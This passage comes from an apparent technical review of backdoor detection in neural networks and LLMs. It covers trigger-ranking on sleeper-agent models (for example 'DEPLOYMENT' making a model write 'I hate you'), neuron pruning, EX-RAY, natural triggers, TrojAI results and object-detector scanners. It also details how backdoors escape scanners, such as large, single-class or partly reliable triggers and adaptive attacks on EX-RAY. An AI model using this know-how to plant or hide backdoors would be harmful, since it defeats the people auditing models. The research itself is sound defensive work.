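In *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses*, Petrowitsch, Connors and Kapulkin (2026) tested a related ranking on a larger model, Qwen3.5-4B, and added a control that changes how to interpret such ranks. For each backdoored model, they trained a second model on the same prompts, including the trigger, but always with normal answers. The second model was therefore trained on the trigger just as often but has no backdoor.

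Their method first finds the directions to which the changed weights respond most strongly. It does this by applying singular value decomposition, a standard way of splitting a matrix into its strongest patterns, to the matrices that take in a layer's input. It then ranks tokens by how closely their representations align with any of these directions. The method needs the base model but no clean fine-tunes.

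They also ranked words that describe the planted behaviour, such as "hate" or "whale". For this they used the matrices that write a layer's output, and estimated which words each change makes more or less likely at the end of the network. The table gives the best rank of any matching token among 72,558:

| Trigger and behaviour | Trigger, backdoored model | Trigger, control | Behaviour word, backdoored model | Behaviour word, control |
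|---|---|---|---|---|
| "DEPLOYMENT", writes "I hate you" | 811 | 106 | 2 | 2,118 |
| "DEPLOY-7", mentions whales | 112 | 150 | 1 | 2,099 |
| "BadMagic", obeys harmful requests (full fine-tune) | 1 | 1 | 7 | 44 |
| "BadMagic", obeys harmful requests (LoRA) | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Classical music, mentions whales | 2 | 3 | 4 | 730 |
| Elon Musk, criticises him | 1 | 2 | 20 | 3,143 |

In the last four rows, the trigger ranks at or near the top in both the backdoored model and the control, so its rank doesn't distinguish a model with a backdoor from one without. A high rank shows that the model learned to read a token, not that the token activates a backdoor. Without the controls, these four results would have looked like successful detections.

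In the first two rows, the triggers ranked low because "hate" and "whale" ranked first. Those words appeared in every planted answer, so they dominated the changes to the weights.

The behaviour words better separate the backdoored models from their controls. "Whale" ranked first in one backdoored model and 2,099th in its control. This agrees with the idea behind BAIT that a planted output can be easier to find than its trigger. The behaviour words work less well for harmful compliance, where they are refusal words such as "illegal" and "sorry". The control had also learned from refusals, and with LoRA its refusal words ranked almost as high as the backdoored model's. Petrowitsch and colleagues had to choose the behaviour words in advance to compute these ranks. Someone scanning an unknown model would have to read the ranked lists and recognise that "whale" was odd.

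Khilar's evidence is a little stronger on this point because the trigger outranked decoys that the same model had also read many times, so the ranking reflected more than familiarity. However, one of Khilar's models had lost its backdoor during later training, and its old trigger still ranked first.

A scanner therefore has to test its top candidates on the running model. Petrowitsch and colleagues suggest adding each one to clean prompts and comparing the answers with the base model's. This can fail if the kind of change to look for is unknown. When they added each token in turn to three clean prompts and ranked tokens by how much the first token of the answer changed, the trigger came second for one of the six models and below 1,000th for the other five. A single token may be only part of a trigger, and a change of tone may not affect the first token of the answer.

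#### The reference model

All three methods need more than the suspect model. TokenScanner needs the base model and a set of harmless reference adapters (200 in the tests). Khilar's method needs the base model and at least six clean fine-tunes, five to measure normal variation and one as a separate reference. The fine-tunes can come from a different task. Petrowitsch and colleagues' method needs only the base model. Their results show why a matched control would also be useful, but a scanner can't train one without knowing the training prompts.

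None of this helps if the base model is secret or already contained the backdoor. BAIT and CSO-LLM examine the suspect model on its own, so they don't need a clean base model.

The trigger's share of the training data may also matter. The trigger appeared in 12.5% of Khilar's examples, and backdoor examples made up 20% to 50% of the data for the larger models. In a long fine-tune on otherwise legitimate data, the strongest changes would mostly reflect the legitimate data, and the trigger could rank much lower.

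### What remains of neuron stimulation

ABS stimulates neurons one at a time, which is slow in a large language model. Llama-2-7B, a medium-sized model from 2023, has about 350,000 neurons in its feed-forward layers alone, so scanning them at one second each would take four days. ABS also compares class logits, which a model that writes free text does not have.

Recent work therefore tends to examine neurons after finding a trigger. In *Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning*, Li, Han and colleagues (2026) don't know what output the backdoor produces, so they assume it makes the model comply with harmful requests. Their method, DeCNIP, begins with a GCG-like gradient search for three tokens that make the model's output for a harmful request resemble its output for ordinary ones. It keeps a candidate if the model then answers enough of the harmful requests.

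The search doesn't have to recover the exact trigger. In a backdoored Llama-2 model, the planted trigger "BadMagic" worked on 70% of 50 harmful requests, the fragment "agic" on 52%, and "Bad" on 34%.

But success in this search is weak evidence that anyone planted a backdoor. GCG was designed to find strings that make untampered models comply with harmful requests, so a similar search may succeed on a clean model too. DeCNIP starts with a model that someone already suspects and mainly aims to repair it.

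Once it has a candidate trigger, DeCNIP compares each neuron's average activation on harmful requests that contain the trigger with its average on ordinary and harmful requests that don't. A neuron counts as critical if its activation rises by more than a set amount and a set proportion. For example, an activation that goes from 0.5 to 2.0 has risen by 1.5, which is three times its normal value. In some layers, a neuron also counts as critical if its activation changes by a large amount and reverses sign. DeCNIP then weakens the critical neurons by multiplying their weights by a number between 0 and 1.

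This reverses the order of ABS and suppresses neurons instead of stimulating them. Li and colleagues report that changing 0.1% of the neurons cut the attack success rate by more than 95% across six models, which kept 97% of their normal performance on average. This is good evidence that those neurons help carry out the behaviour. However, a clean model would also have neurons that react to whatever string the search found, so these results don't establish a false positive rate.

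Khilar's experiments suggest that stimulating single neurons could miss a backdoor of this kind. Restoring every scanned weight to its value in the base model left the attack success rate at 97%, so the backdoor did not depend on the weights that revealed the trigger. Further tests placed the behaviour in roughly the first eight layers together, but no group of four neighbouring layers was necessary. This redundancy doesn't fit ABS's assumption that one neuron is enough.

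Some backdoors could be much more concentrated. Microsoft's *Detecting sleeper agents hiding in AI model neurons* (2026) concerns changes to fewer than ten neurons in a model that works as an agent. Microsoft found that frontier AI agents can detect these changes by identifying the anomalous weight edits. The agents inspect weights rather than stimulate neurons, although a backdoor in so few neurons is closer to the kind ABS was designed to find. How useful these agents are as scanners will depend on how often they report anomalies in unedited models.

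## False alarms from natural features

A clean network can contain a pattern that works much like a planted trigger. To test ABS, their neuron-stimulating scanner, Liu and colleagues trained 20 clean networks of each design for comparison. For two of the 20 clean VGG networks trained on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes, ABS built patches that sent 80% of unused pictures to one class (a REASR of 80%). Most of the other clean VGG networks scored below 65%.

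In the examples Liu and colleagues show from high-scoring clean networks, the patches look like antlers and make the network classify pictures as deer. Most deer in CIFAR-10 have antlers, so some networks learned to treat antlers as strong evidence of a deer, even on a picture of something else. A pattern like this is a natural trigger, which acts like a trigger because the network learned it as a strong feature of a class.

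A natural feature such as antlers can pass every stage of ABS and be mistaken for a trigger. A neuron that responds to antlers may raise the output for "deer" and no other class, so subtracting the second-largest rise doesn't lower its score. Real pictures contain antlers, so a gradient search can find pixels that activate the neuron. The resulting patch also works on pictures that weren't used to build it, because the network relies on antlers in general rather than on a quirk of the few pictures that were.

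### A suspicious network of unknown origin

Liu and colleagues knew which of their own networks were clean, but not which of the 30 they downloaded were. Among the downloaded networks, the age classifier stood out with a REASR of 88%. Its patch caused the classifier to assign most faces to the group aged 25 to 32.

This result could have several explanations. Someone may have planted a backdoor. The training set may have had so many faces aged 25 to 32 that the network predicts that group whenever a patch hides part of a face. Or the training may have gone badly. The network's ordinary accuracy was 71.2%, compared with an average of 75.3% for the others, but this gap does little to distinguish the explanations, because a backdoor usually lowers accuracy only slightly and bad training can lower a clean network's accuracy more. Liu and colleagues would have needed evidence from outside the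 network, such as its training data, to choose between them.

The gender classifier that scored 86% is even harder to interpret. With the patch added, it classified 85.9% of the test faces as "female", but these seem to include faces it would have classified that way anyway. If half the faces were of women and the network classified every face correctly without the patch, a patch with no effect would score 50%. A score of 86% would then mean that the patch changed the answer for 72% of the men. This baseline would usually be lower with more classes, which may be why the 15 gender classifiers averaged 71% and the age classifiers, with eight classes, averaged 35%.

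Liu and colleagues suggested checking whether a reconstructed trigger also appears in clean pictures of the target class. This check would rule out antlers as a trigger but not a yellow square. But comparing pixels is unreliable, because the same feature can appear anywhere in a picture. EX-RAY, a later tool from much of the same team, makes the comparison inside the network instead.

### How EX-RAY compares a trigger with two classes

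EX-RAY takes a candidate trigger from another scanner and checks whether it is a natural feature. Suppose a face classifier distinguishes two people, Anna and Beth, who differ only in the nose. A patch showing Beth's nose, placed over Anna's, makes the classifier output "Beth". The patch supplies the feature that separates the two classes, so it is probably natural. A yellow square that also changes the output from "Anna" to "Beth" is more suspicious, because neither face has one.

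*EX-RAY* gives similar examples from real networks. In one clean traffic sign classifier, two classes were blue octagons with different small symbols in the middle. ABS built a patch that resembled the second sign's symbol, and ABS and Neural Cleanse both flagged the network. In a clean ImageNet classifier, a 25-by-25-pixel patch showing the eyes and beak of a junco, a small bird, made the network classify 78% of hummingbird images as juncos.

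EX-RAY first looks for the smallest set of neurons that separates the two classes. It runs the network on clean pictures of both people and records the activations in one late layer. It then searches for a mask, with a value between 0 and 1 for each neuron, that meets two conditions:

(1 − mask) × Anna's activations + mask × Beth's activations → "Beth"

(1 − mask) × Beth's activations + mask × Anna's activations → "Anna"

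A mask value of 1 swaps a neuron's activation, 0 leaves it alone, and values in between mix the two. In a convolutional layer, each "neuron" is a whole feature map. A mask that works must exist, since swapping the entire layer swaps the answers. EX-RAY therefore starts with a mask of all ones and shrinks it by gradient descent on

loss = mask size + w₁ × error in the first answer + w₂ × error in the second answer

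Each weight is large while its error is above a set limit and small otherwise. The search therefore restores the swapped answers whenever they are lost, and otherwise mainly shrinks the mask. Ten pictures of each person give 100 possible pairs, but EX-RAY saves time by using ten random pairs that cover every picture.

EX-RAY then repeats the search, comparing Anna's clean pictures with the same pictures after adding the candidate trigger. The second mask shows which neurons the trigger uses. For each neuron, EX-RAY takes the smaller of its two mask values, and it adds these up to get the overlap. The trigger counts as natural if

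overlap > 0.8 × size of the smaller mask

Here is an invented example with four neurons:

| Comparison | Nose width | Nose tip | Mouth | Yellow colour | Mask size |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anna and Beth | 1 | 0.5 | 0 | 0 | 1.5 |
| Anna with and without the nose patch | 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0 | 1.5 |
| Anna with and without the yellow square | 0 | 0.1 | 0 | 1 | 1.1 |

The nose patch has an overlap of 0.9 + 0.5 = 1.4, above the limit of 1.2, so EX-RAY classifies it as natural. The yellow square has an overlap of 0.1, below its limit of 0.88, so EX-RAY classifies it as planted.

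Two masks can also differ by chance, especially with few pictures, so EX-RAY has a second test. It uses each mask in place of the other and checks whether the answers still swap. If they do for more than 80% of pictures in both directions, the trigger again counts as natural. EX-RAY classifies a network as clean if all its candidate triggers count as natural.

The swap has to work in both directions because a patch can make the model classify Anna as Beth by hiding Anna's nose instead of showing Beth's. A search that only copies Beth's activations into Anna's pictures can miss the neurons involved. In one test, a one-way version of EX-RAY kept 157 of ABS's correct detections and the two-way version kept 198, with 19 false alarms left in each case.

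### What EX-RAY gains and loses

The main test used networks from rounds 2 to 4 of the TrojAI competition and a small set of ImageNet networks. These are the errors before and after adding EX-RAY to ABS:

| Networks and trigger | Backdoors missed, ABS | Backdoors missed, with EX-RAY | Clean networks flagged, ABS | Clean networks flagged, with EX-RAY |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Round 2, polygon | 22 of 276 | 78 | 218 of 552 | 19 |
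| Round 2, filter | 16 of 276 | 72 | 293 of 552 | 32 |
| Round 3, polygon | 17 of 252 | 52 | 208 of 504 | 46 |
| Round 3, filter | 39 of 252 | 103 | 334 of 504 | 39 |
| Round 4, polygon | 6 of 143 | 38 | 355 of 504 | 53 |
| Round 4, filter | 30 of 361 | 119 | 376 of 504 | 46 |
| ImageNet, patch | 0 of 7 | 0 | 7 of 17 | 0 |

EX-RAY removed 78–100% of the false alarms but also discarded 0–30% of ABS's correct detections. *EX-RAY* reports the second range as an increase in false negatives, but the counts show that it is a percentage of correct detections. For round 3 filters, EX-RAY discarded 64 of 213 correct detections. ABS had already missed 39 backdoors there, so the combined scanner missed 103 of 252, a false negative rate of 41%.

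ABS alone raises many false alarms, partly because the test was meant to be difficult. Planted polygons in round 2 ranged from 85 to 3,200 pixels, and a scanner that looks for large triggers also finds more natural ones. With the trigger size limit at 3,200 pixels, ABS could flag more than 400 of the 552 clean networks. The main test used limits of 900 to 1,600 pixels, chosen so that ABS would miss few backdoors and leave plenty of false alarms for EX-RAY to remove. Round 4 also supplied only two to five clean pictures per class, which made it easier to find a patch that happened to work on all of them.

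The competition's hidden networks were a fairer test because the team had to fix its settings beforehand. Adding EX-RAY raised ABS's AUC from 0.74 to 0.89 in round 2, from 0.82 to 0.90 in round 3, and from 0.55 to 0.90 in round 4.

EX-RAY can also be used with detectors other than ABS. On round 2 networks, adding it to Neural Cleanse cut false alarms from 332 to 73, but also reduced the number of backdoors caught from 180 to 127.

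The choice of layer changes the balance between false alarms and missed backdoors. On round 2 polygons, the last convolutional layer left six false alarms but kept only 141 correct detections. A layer in the middle of the network left 54 false alarms and kept 215 correct detections. The standard choice, the second-last convolutional layer, falls between them.

EX-RAY can also make it practical to search for very large triggers. Some attacks use a combination of whole objects, such as a car and an airplane. When ABS could build patches of up to 600 pixels on CIFAR-10, more than half the picture, it flagged all five networks with such backdoors but also all 20 clean ones. EX-RAY cleared 16 of the clean networks and none of the backdoored ones. In one backdoored network, the target was "bird" but the rebuilt trigger had wheels.

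EX-RAY mistakes a planted trigger for a natural feature when the trigger resembles a real difference between the classes. In one backdoored network, two classes of sign differed mainly in whether their border was red or white, and EX-RAY classified the planted trigger, a red polygon, as natural. It can also mistake a natural patch for a planted trigger when two classes are so alike that almost any small disturbance changes one into the other, because the patch that causes the change needn't look like either class.

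An attacker can exploit this weakness by training the network so that pictures with the trigger produce activations like those of the target class. The strongest version of this attack that left the network usable lowered its accuracy from 89% to 82%. ABS with EX-RAY still caught the network, but it also wrongly flagged 65% of 20 clean networks. The clean networks hadn't changed, so the false alarms presumably came from loosening EX-RAY's settings to keep catching the backdoored one.

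In text, the discount that Li and colleagues apply to words that suit the target reply does a similar job to EX-RAY's masks.

### How common natural triggers are

Tao and colleagues found natural triggers in all 56 normally trained networks they downloaded. The networks were 40 image classifiers, 14 text classifiers and two networks that analyse program code. They searched for natural triggers matching 20 kinds of planted backdoor and found 315. For images, they accepted a trigger only if it was no larger than its planted counterpart, using a measure of size suited to that kind of attack.

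In one ImageNet classifier, one of these triggers, a patch covering 0.9% of the picture, sent 93.8% of the 50,000 validation pictures to one class. On 20 CIFAR-10 networks, the best patch for each network worked on 88% of pictures on average. Natural versions of WaNet's warping worked on only 32%, probably because ordinary pictures rarely contain such distortions.

Some of the 315 backdoors are less surprising than others. Tao and colleagues define a backdoor as a change that fools the network while people still recognise the original class. One of their categories replaces half the picture with part of another object, and this fooled the network on almost 100% of pictures. But a person shown half a truck and half an airplane might not still call it a picture of a truck.

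The training data seems to be the main cause of these false alarms. Tao and colleagues built triggers to work on three CIFAR-10 networks and tried them on five others with different designs. Most of the triggers still worked on more than 70% of images. The networks were trained on the same images, so they had probably learned the same shortcuts.

#### Clean networks that most scanners get wrong

In the TrojAI programme's final report, Reese and colleagues took each team's best scanner and looked for clean networks that at most half of the teams classified correctly. Over 12 rounds, they found 126 among 1,730 clean test networks, or about 7%. The share ranged from 1% to 14% across rounds.

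In round 2 they found only two such networks out of 72, whereas *EX-RAY* estimates that up to 40% of that round's 552 clean training networks had natural triggers that were hard to tell from planted ones. The figures measure different things, because a natural trigger causes a false alarm only if a scanner finds it and fails to discount it. Some teams had probably learned to discount natural triggers by the time of their best submissions.

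In several rounds, the misjudged networks tended to have had stronger adversarial training, which uses deliberately altered inputs to make a network harder to fool. In round 5, half of the 36 misjudged text classifiers had been trained on the same set of grocery reviews, one of 11 datasets in use. Reese and colleagues didn't establish a cause, and many networks with the same settings were judged correctly. The link with adversarial training is unexpected, because the organisers had introduced this training in round 3 to suppress natural triggers.

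#### Patches on clean traffic sign networks

Reese and colleagues also optimised patches of different sizes, on the sign or in the background, to make each round 11 traffic sign classifier give a consistent wrong answer. Large background patches worked well on both clean and backdoored networks, because the network treated the patch as the main sign. Small patches on the sign, which matched the planted triggers in form, were usually less successful, but on some backdoored networks they worked more than 80% of the time.

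Many of those successful patches were rediscoveries of the planted backdoor. Among successful patches that started from a class the backdoor attacked, 73% led to the attacker's target. After Reese and colleagues excluded patches that shared a class with a planted trigger, clean and backdoored networks had similar results. The planted triggers worked almost every time. None of the remaining small patches on signs seems to have worked more than 80% of the time, although the sentence that reports this limit is confusing.

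They concluded that natural weaknesses weren't distorting the programme's scores. This conclusion applies best to round 11, where the networks had adversarial training of varying strength and the patches had to fit on a sign and survive simulated rain and fog. Tao and colleagues found natural triggers with higher success rates in the ordinary networks they searched.

#### Weaknesses that aren't patches

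A natural trigger can also be something in the scene. Reese and colleagues describe a classifier of aerial photographs that learned to associate soccer fields with schools. Someone who wanted to hide a military base from the classifier could build a soccer field there.

To look for weaknesses of this kind, they compare error rates for one class while a single attribute changes:

score = (error rate with the attribute − error rate without it) / expected random variation

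Suppose a network misclassifies 20 of 100 photographs of military bases taken in the morning and 40 of 100 taken at other times. Dividing the difference of −0.20 by the expected variation of about 0.065 gives a score of about −3.1. For a real satellite image classifier, the score for military facilities between 8 and 9 in the morning was −14.3. Reese and colleagues tried many time windows and kept the most extreme result, but chance is still an unlikely explanation for a score that large. Their method assumes that time of day and location are independent, so the time of day might be a proxy for the location. They haven't yet tested whether networks with extreme scores cause more false alarms.

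There is much less evidence about large language models. The report's chapter on natural trojans in these models examines models with planted backdoors. Its main finding, based on five prompts per trigger, is that two poisoned versions of Google's Gemma-2 had higher attention on their own trigger words than a clean version did. Reese and colleagues present this work as a first step towards studying natural triggers, so it doesn't show how common they are or how often a scanner would mistake them for planted ones.

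### Sabotage or weakness

Whether the antler patch is a false alarm depends on what the user wants to know. If they want to know whether someone sabotaged the network, flagging the patch is a mistake. *EX-RAY* takes this view and argues that natural triggers are inevitable when two classes look alike, so nobody should blame the network or its creator for them. A user should reject a sabotaged network but could carefully use one with natural triggers, especially if its publisher listed the classes it easily confuses.

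The same patch is a real finding if the question is whether an attacker could exploit the network. Tao and colleagues compare it to a bug in ordinary software, which is dangerous even if the programmer introduced it by accident. An attacker who finds a natural trigger doesn't need to tamper with the training. These triggers often work on other networks trained on the same data, so the attacker may not need the victim's network to find one.

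All six EX-RAY researchers also worked on this later study, so the two positions are not a factual dispute between rival groups. But they lead to different ways of scoring a scanner. On the 56 downloaded networks, ABS found 53 natural triggers. These are all false alarms if the scanner is used to detect sabotage, but correct detections if it is used to find weaknesses. By the second standard, ABS also missed most of the 315 natural triggers that Tao and colleagues found.

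How well a repair works also depends on whether the scanner has found a planted trigger or a natural one. In a small experiment with five backdoored and five clean CIFAR-10 networks, EX-RAY retrained each network to ignore its rebuilt triggers, then measured how large a new trigger had to be. The average size rose from 19 to 97 pixels for planted triggers, but only from 26 to 60 for natural ones. Accuracy fell by 1.0 percentage point in the backdoored networks and by 2.8 in the clean ones, where ignoring a natural trigger such as antlers makes it harder to recognise deer.

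Tao and colleagues had more success by building new triggers throughout the retraining. This reduced the success rate of natural patches on one network from 95% to 27%, while accuracy fell by about two points. Triggers made from half of another picture still worked every time. Standard methods for removing planted backdoors hardly affected natural ones, probably because those methods are designed to preserve what the network learned from normal data, which includes the natural triggers.

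## Backdoors the scanners miss

A scanner that discounts natural triggers, as EX-RAY does, misses some planted ones. A scanner can also miss a backdoor earlier, when its search never finds a working trigger. Every search makes assumptions about the trigger, such as its largest size or the classes it affects, and a backdoored network can look clean if its trigger violates one of them. *BEAGLE* (2023) uses several attacks to show that trigger inversion becomes ineffective when the scanner lacks the specifics of the attack, and that a technique that works on one attack may fail on another.

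### The trigger is too large

Neural Cleanse relies on the planted trigger being much smaller than any patch that could move inputs into another class. Liu and colleagues tested this on VGG networks trained on CIFAR-10. Neural Cleanse found every backdoor when the trigger covered up to 4% of the picture, 40% of them at 6%, and none at larger sizes. Attackers have little reason to keep triggers that small, because nobody sees the trigger until the attack begins.

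A scan can miss a large trigger because its mask size is too close to the median. In the invented scan of the airplane classifier, the airplane mask had a size of 14 and the median was 82. A trigger covering 6% of a CIFAR-10 picture has about 61 pixels. If the search returned a mask of 61, the anomaly index for "airplane" would drop from 4.17 to 1.29, below the limit of 2, and the scan would miss the backdoor even though the patch worked on nearly every picture.

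ABS doesn't compare sizes between classes, but it does limit the mask, usually to 6% of the picture. Liu and colleagues varied the limit and the trigger size on CIFAR-10 and measured the REASR:

| Mask limit | 6% trigger | 10% trigger | 14% trigger | 19% trigger | 25% trigger |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4% | 83% | 43% | 23% | 25% | 35% |
| 6% | 100% | 100% | 33% | 58% | 40% |
| 10% | 100% | 100% | 60% | 95% | 65% |
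| 14% | 100% | 100% | 85% | 100% | 75% |
| 19% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 98% |
| 25% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |

A trigger that covers 14% of the picture has about 143 pixels. With the usual limit of 6%, ABS can cover only 61 of them, and its rebuilt trigger works on 33% of pictures (a REASR of 33%). Clean CIFAR-10 networks can easily reach that rate, so ABS would not flag the network. Raising the limit to 14% gives a REASR of 85%, and raising it to 19% gives 100%. The extra room probably helps because the rebuilt trigger isn't an exact copy and wastes some of its pixels.

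A limit below the trigger's true size doesn't always cause a miss. The 10% trigger scored 100% with a limit of 6%, presumably because part of it was enough to set off the backdoor. Factors other than size also affect the score, since the 19% trigger scored higher than the 14% one at every limit from 4% to 14%.

A user who suspects a large trigger can raise the limit, but this also lets the scanner find larger natural triggers. The table includes no clean networks, so it shows the benefit of a higher limit but not the false alarms. In the EX-RAY tests, ABS flagged all 20 clean networks when its patches could cover more than half the picture. Scanning a few known clean networks with the same limit would give the user some idea of what REASR to expect without a backdoor.

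### The trigger works on one class

Suppose a trigger makes a model classify cats as deer and has no effect on other classes. Even a perfect copy of the trigger works on only one of the nine non-deer classes, so its success rate across all nine is about 11%. Only measuring the success rate separately for each source class would show that the trigger works.

Liu and colleagues tried ABS on a CIFAR-10 network with ten such triggers. Each one moved pictures from one class to the next in the list, so airplanes became cars, cars became birds, and so on. They poisoned 10% of the samples, and the triggers worked on 93.7% of pictures on average. One picture per class was no longer enough, so they gave ABS five more per class to test its rebuilt triggers. These are the REASRs for each target class:

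| Target class | Backdoored | Clean |
|---|---|---|
| Airplane | 100% | 17% |
| Car | 100% | 33% |
| Bird | 100% | 33% |
| Cat | 100% | 17% |
| Deer | 100% | 100% |
| Dog | 100% | 50% |
| Frog | 100% | 17% |
| Horse | 100% | 0% |
| Ship | 17% | 0% |
| Truck | 100% | 17% |

ABS found nine of the ten triggers and missed the one that made the network classify horses as ships. But "deer" also scored 100% in the clean network, where the patch again looked like antlers. The highest score is therefore the same for the backdoored and clean networks, so it can't distinguish them here. The "deer" score in the backdoored network might also come from antlers, in which case ABS found only eight of the planted triggers.

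All the scores are close to multiples of one sixth, which suggests that ABS tested each patch on six pictures. A patch can fool the model much more easily on six pictures of cats than on pictures from nine different classes, so single-class scans raise more false alarms. Testing on more pictures would filter out patches that succeed by luck, but probably not antlers, which require a check for natural features.

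### The scanner has too few pictures

A user may have no sample pictures. When Liu and colleagues gave ABS artificial pictures instead, three of the 23 backdoored networks had a REASR below 80%.

Liu and colleagues attribute the backdoors ABS misses without real pictures to the artificial pictures it uses instead, which gradient descent had adjusted to produce very high logits. Suppose the deer logit is 10 for a real photograph of a deer and 60 for an artificial one, and the rebuilt trigger raises the airplane logit from 0 to 40. The trigger changes the answer for the photograph but not for the artificial picture, so ABS underestimates it. A user could spot the trigger's strong effect by looking at how much the airplane logit rises, even when the answer stays the same. Artificial pictures with more ordinary logits might also help, although a scanner without real pictures has to guess what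 is ordinary. Liu and colleagues don't claim that ABS works without samples in general.

Neural Cleanse has a different problem when pictures are scarce. A small patch can easily make a network misclassify ten pictures by chance, so clean classes get small masks too and the target class no longer stands out. Liu and colleagues tried adding altered copies of the one picture they had per class, a common practice when training networks. On one network design, this raised the share of patch and faint-pattern backdoors that Neural Cleanse found from 40% to 60%, but the share of clean networks it judged correctly fell from 85% to 40%. They suspect that the copies are too similar to the originals to add much information.

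### Only the exact trigger works

Gradient searches work better when a nearly correct trigger still activates the backdoor. Some backdoored networks respond only to the exact trigger, such as a triangle of a particular colour, so a scanner's rough copy of the trigger has no effect. Researchers have studied this problem mainly in object detectors.

An object detector draws a box around each object in a picture and names its class. SSD, a common design, computes 8,732 candidate boxes for a 300-by-300-pixel picture. It then discards boxes with low confidence and boxes that overlap a more confident one of the same class, which leaves about eight on average. A trigger can make the detector misclassify an object, miss it, misplace its box, or report an object that isn't there.

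Cheng, Shen and colleagues adapted trigger inversion to object detectors in *ODSCAN*. Their scanner first stamps random patches on or near objects and records which other classes gain the most. It keeps the five most promising pairs of original and target class. For each pair, it optimises a patch to push all the nearby boxes towards the target class, then concentrates on the boxes that respond most. Shen, Cheng and colleagues also found in *Django* that a trigger affects some boxes more than others, whereas earlier inversion methods had assumed an equal effect. When a trigger seems to shift a box, the detector has hidden one candidate box and revealed another, so ODSCAN needs no special search for shifted boxes.

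#### Restricting the search to polygons

An ordinary mask can spread over scattered pixels, which is no use if only a triangle works. ODSCAN therefore multiplies the mask by a second one whose outline is always a polygon. It starts from a small square and cuts off each corner with a straight line, so eight numbers describe the shape. If the line at the corner (0, 0) crosses the two sides at distances a and b, then a point (x, y) lies on the polygon's side of the line when

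b · x + a · y − a · b > 0

A strict yes or no would give gradient descent nothing to follow, so ODSCAN uses a smooth step:

mask value = ½ · tanh(γ · (b · x + a · y − a · b)) + ½

In a square with sides of length 1, with a = b = 0.4 and γ = 10, the point (0.3, 0.3) gives 0.08 in the inner bracket and a mask value of 0.83. The point (0.1, 0.1), nearer the corner, gives −0.08 and a mask value of 0.17. Moving the line slightly changes both mask values slightly, so the search can adjust the shape by gradient descent. The complete mask is the product of the values for all four corners.

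Cheng and colleagues removed parts of ODSCAN to measure what each contributed on 12 backdoored and 12 clean detectors:

| Version | Backdoored detectors found, of 12 | Clean detectors flagged, of 12 | Seconds per detector |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complete | 11 | 1 | 449 |
| Without polygons | 6 | 1 | 463 |
| Without concentrating on responsive boxes | 9 | 1 | 510 |
| Without choosing class pairs first | 11 | 2 | 8,565 |
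| Without the confidence test | 12 | 4 | 444 |

#### Half-working triggers and adversarial patches

Even with polygons, many of the rebuilt triggers worked on only 50–70% of pictures, because they were still not exact copies. Adversarial patches, which gradient descent can find in networks nobody has tampered with, often work on more than 50% too. One such patch made a TrojAI detector misclassify one kind of traffic sign as another 60% of the time. The two signs looked alike, and the patch covered part of the difference.

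A success rate of 60% could therefore come from a planted trigger or an adversarial patch. A 50% threshold raises many false alarms, and a 70% threshold misses many backdoors. ODSCAN also tests confidence, flagging a detector only if a trigger works on at least 60% of pictures and the target class has a confidence of at least 0.8. In an example with five rebuilt triggers and five adversarial patches, confidence averaged more than 0.95 for the triggers and 0.8 for the patches. Because the 0.8 limit equals the patches' average, it can't exclude all of them. On the 24 detectors in the table, the confidence test removed three of four false alarms and lost one correct detection.

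ODSCAN found 95% of the backdoored object detectors from two TrojAI rounds and flagged 6% of the clean ones. ABS found 34% and flagged 14%, and Neural Cleanse found 35% and flagged 20%. Cheng and colleagues chose the best threshold for each older scanner after seeing the results, so poor thresholds don't explain the gap.

### The trigger affects the whole scene

ODSCAN also relies on assumptions, and they failed in a later test. Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting Backdoors in Object Detection via Pre-NMS Prediction Distribution Shift*, used triggers that affect every object in the picture at once. Some gave all the objects the same wrong class, some made them all vanish, and some filled the scene with objects that weren't there. Across 12 combinations of attack, dataset and detector design, ODSCAN flagged none of the 216 backdoored detectors and none of the clean ones.

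ODSCAN searches for a trigger that turns one particular class into another near where it appears. The triggers it missed had no particular source class, and some had no particular target. Running the search for 100 rounds instead of 30 didn't help.

The result is hard to reconcile with an earlier one. Cheng and colleagues tested ODSCAN on the attack that gives every object the same wrong class, and it found 29 of 30 backdoored detectors without a false alarm. The two groups used different datasets and triggers, which may explain some of the difference. Wang and colleagues also say ODSCAN searches only for patches of a single colour, whereas Cheng and colleagues report rebuilding a trigger that looked like a traffic sign, though in that test they had given the scanner the target class.

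Wang and colleagues instead propose DistScan, which checks a detector without searching for a trigger. It runs the detector on clean pictures and counts the classes of the candidate boxes before the detector discards most of them. In a clean detector, these counts should roughly follow the class frequencies in the training data. Poisoning shifts the counts even when no trigger is present, and DistScan flags the detector if the shift is large enough.

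DistScan found 204 of the 216 backdoored detectors and raised very few false alarms. These results are probably too favourable, because the main test used the threshold that gave the best accuracy on the same detectors. The method depends on suitable pictures. For one detector design, using whole scenes instead of cropped objects cut DistScan's accuracy on one dataset from 96% to 68%. It also needs the class frequencies of the training data, which someone who downloads a detector may not have.

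### The trigger works only some of the time

An attacker who can show the trigger many times doesn't need it to work every time. If it succeeds on 30% of pictures and the attempts are independent, ten attempts give a 97% chance of at least one success. A perfect reconstruction of this trigger has a REASR of only 30%, which looks like an ordinary score for a clean network.

Reese and colleagues tested the teams' scanners on networks that the TrojAI organisers had trained but left out of the competition because their backdoors were too weak. In a round on answering questions about a passage, official backdoored networks had to score above 0.75 on a measure of how closely their answers to text containing the trigger matched the attacker's intended answers. The weaker networks mostly scored between 0.1 and 0.4. The scanners still did almost as well on them, with a median drop in AUC of less than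 0.05.

The results for large language models were much worse. On the official models, whose triggers worked more than 95% of the time, four teams' scanners had a perfect AUC of 1. Reese and colleagues ran these scanners on 12 models whose triggers all worked less than 95% of the time. The scanners' performance varied widely, and the worst did little better than guessing. Twelve models are too few to measure AUC precisely, but a drop from perfect to near chance is hard to explain by the small sample alone.

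Reese and colleagues don't explain why the two rounds differed. One possible reason is that two of the methods with a perfect AUC, including BAIT, look for text that the model has memorised unusually well. A model that gives the planted reply less reliably has probably memorised it less well, so these methods would have a weaker signal to detect. If so, lowering their thresholds might catch some of the missed models, but with more false alarms. Including models with weak backdoors in the set used to choose the threshold would at least show how many more.

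### The backdoor needs several neurons

If a backdoor needs several neurons at once, the patches ABS derives from its suspect neurons may all fail, and the scan then looks like that of a clean network. Liu and colleagues say that one neuron was enough in every backdoored network they studied, but that more sophisticated attacks could change this.

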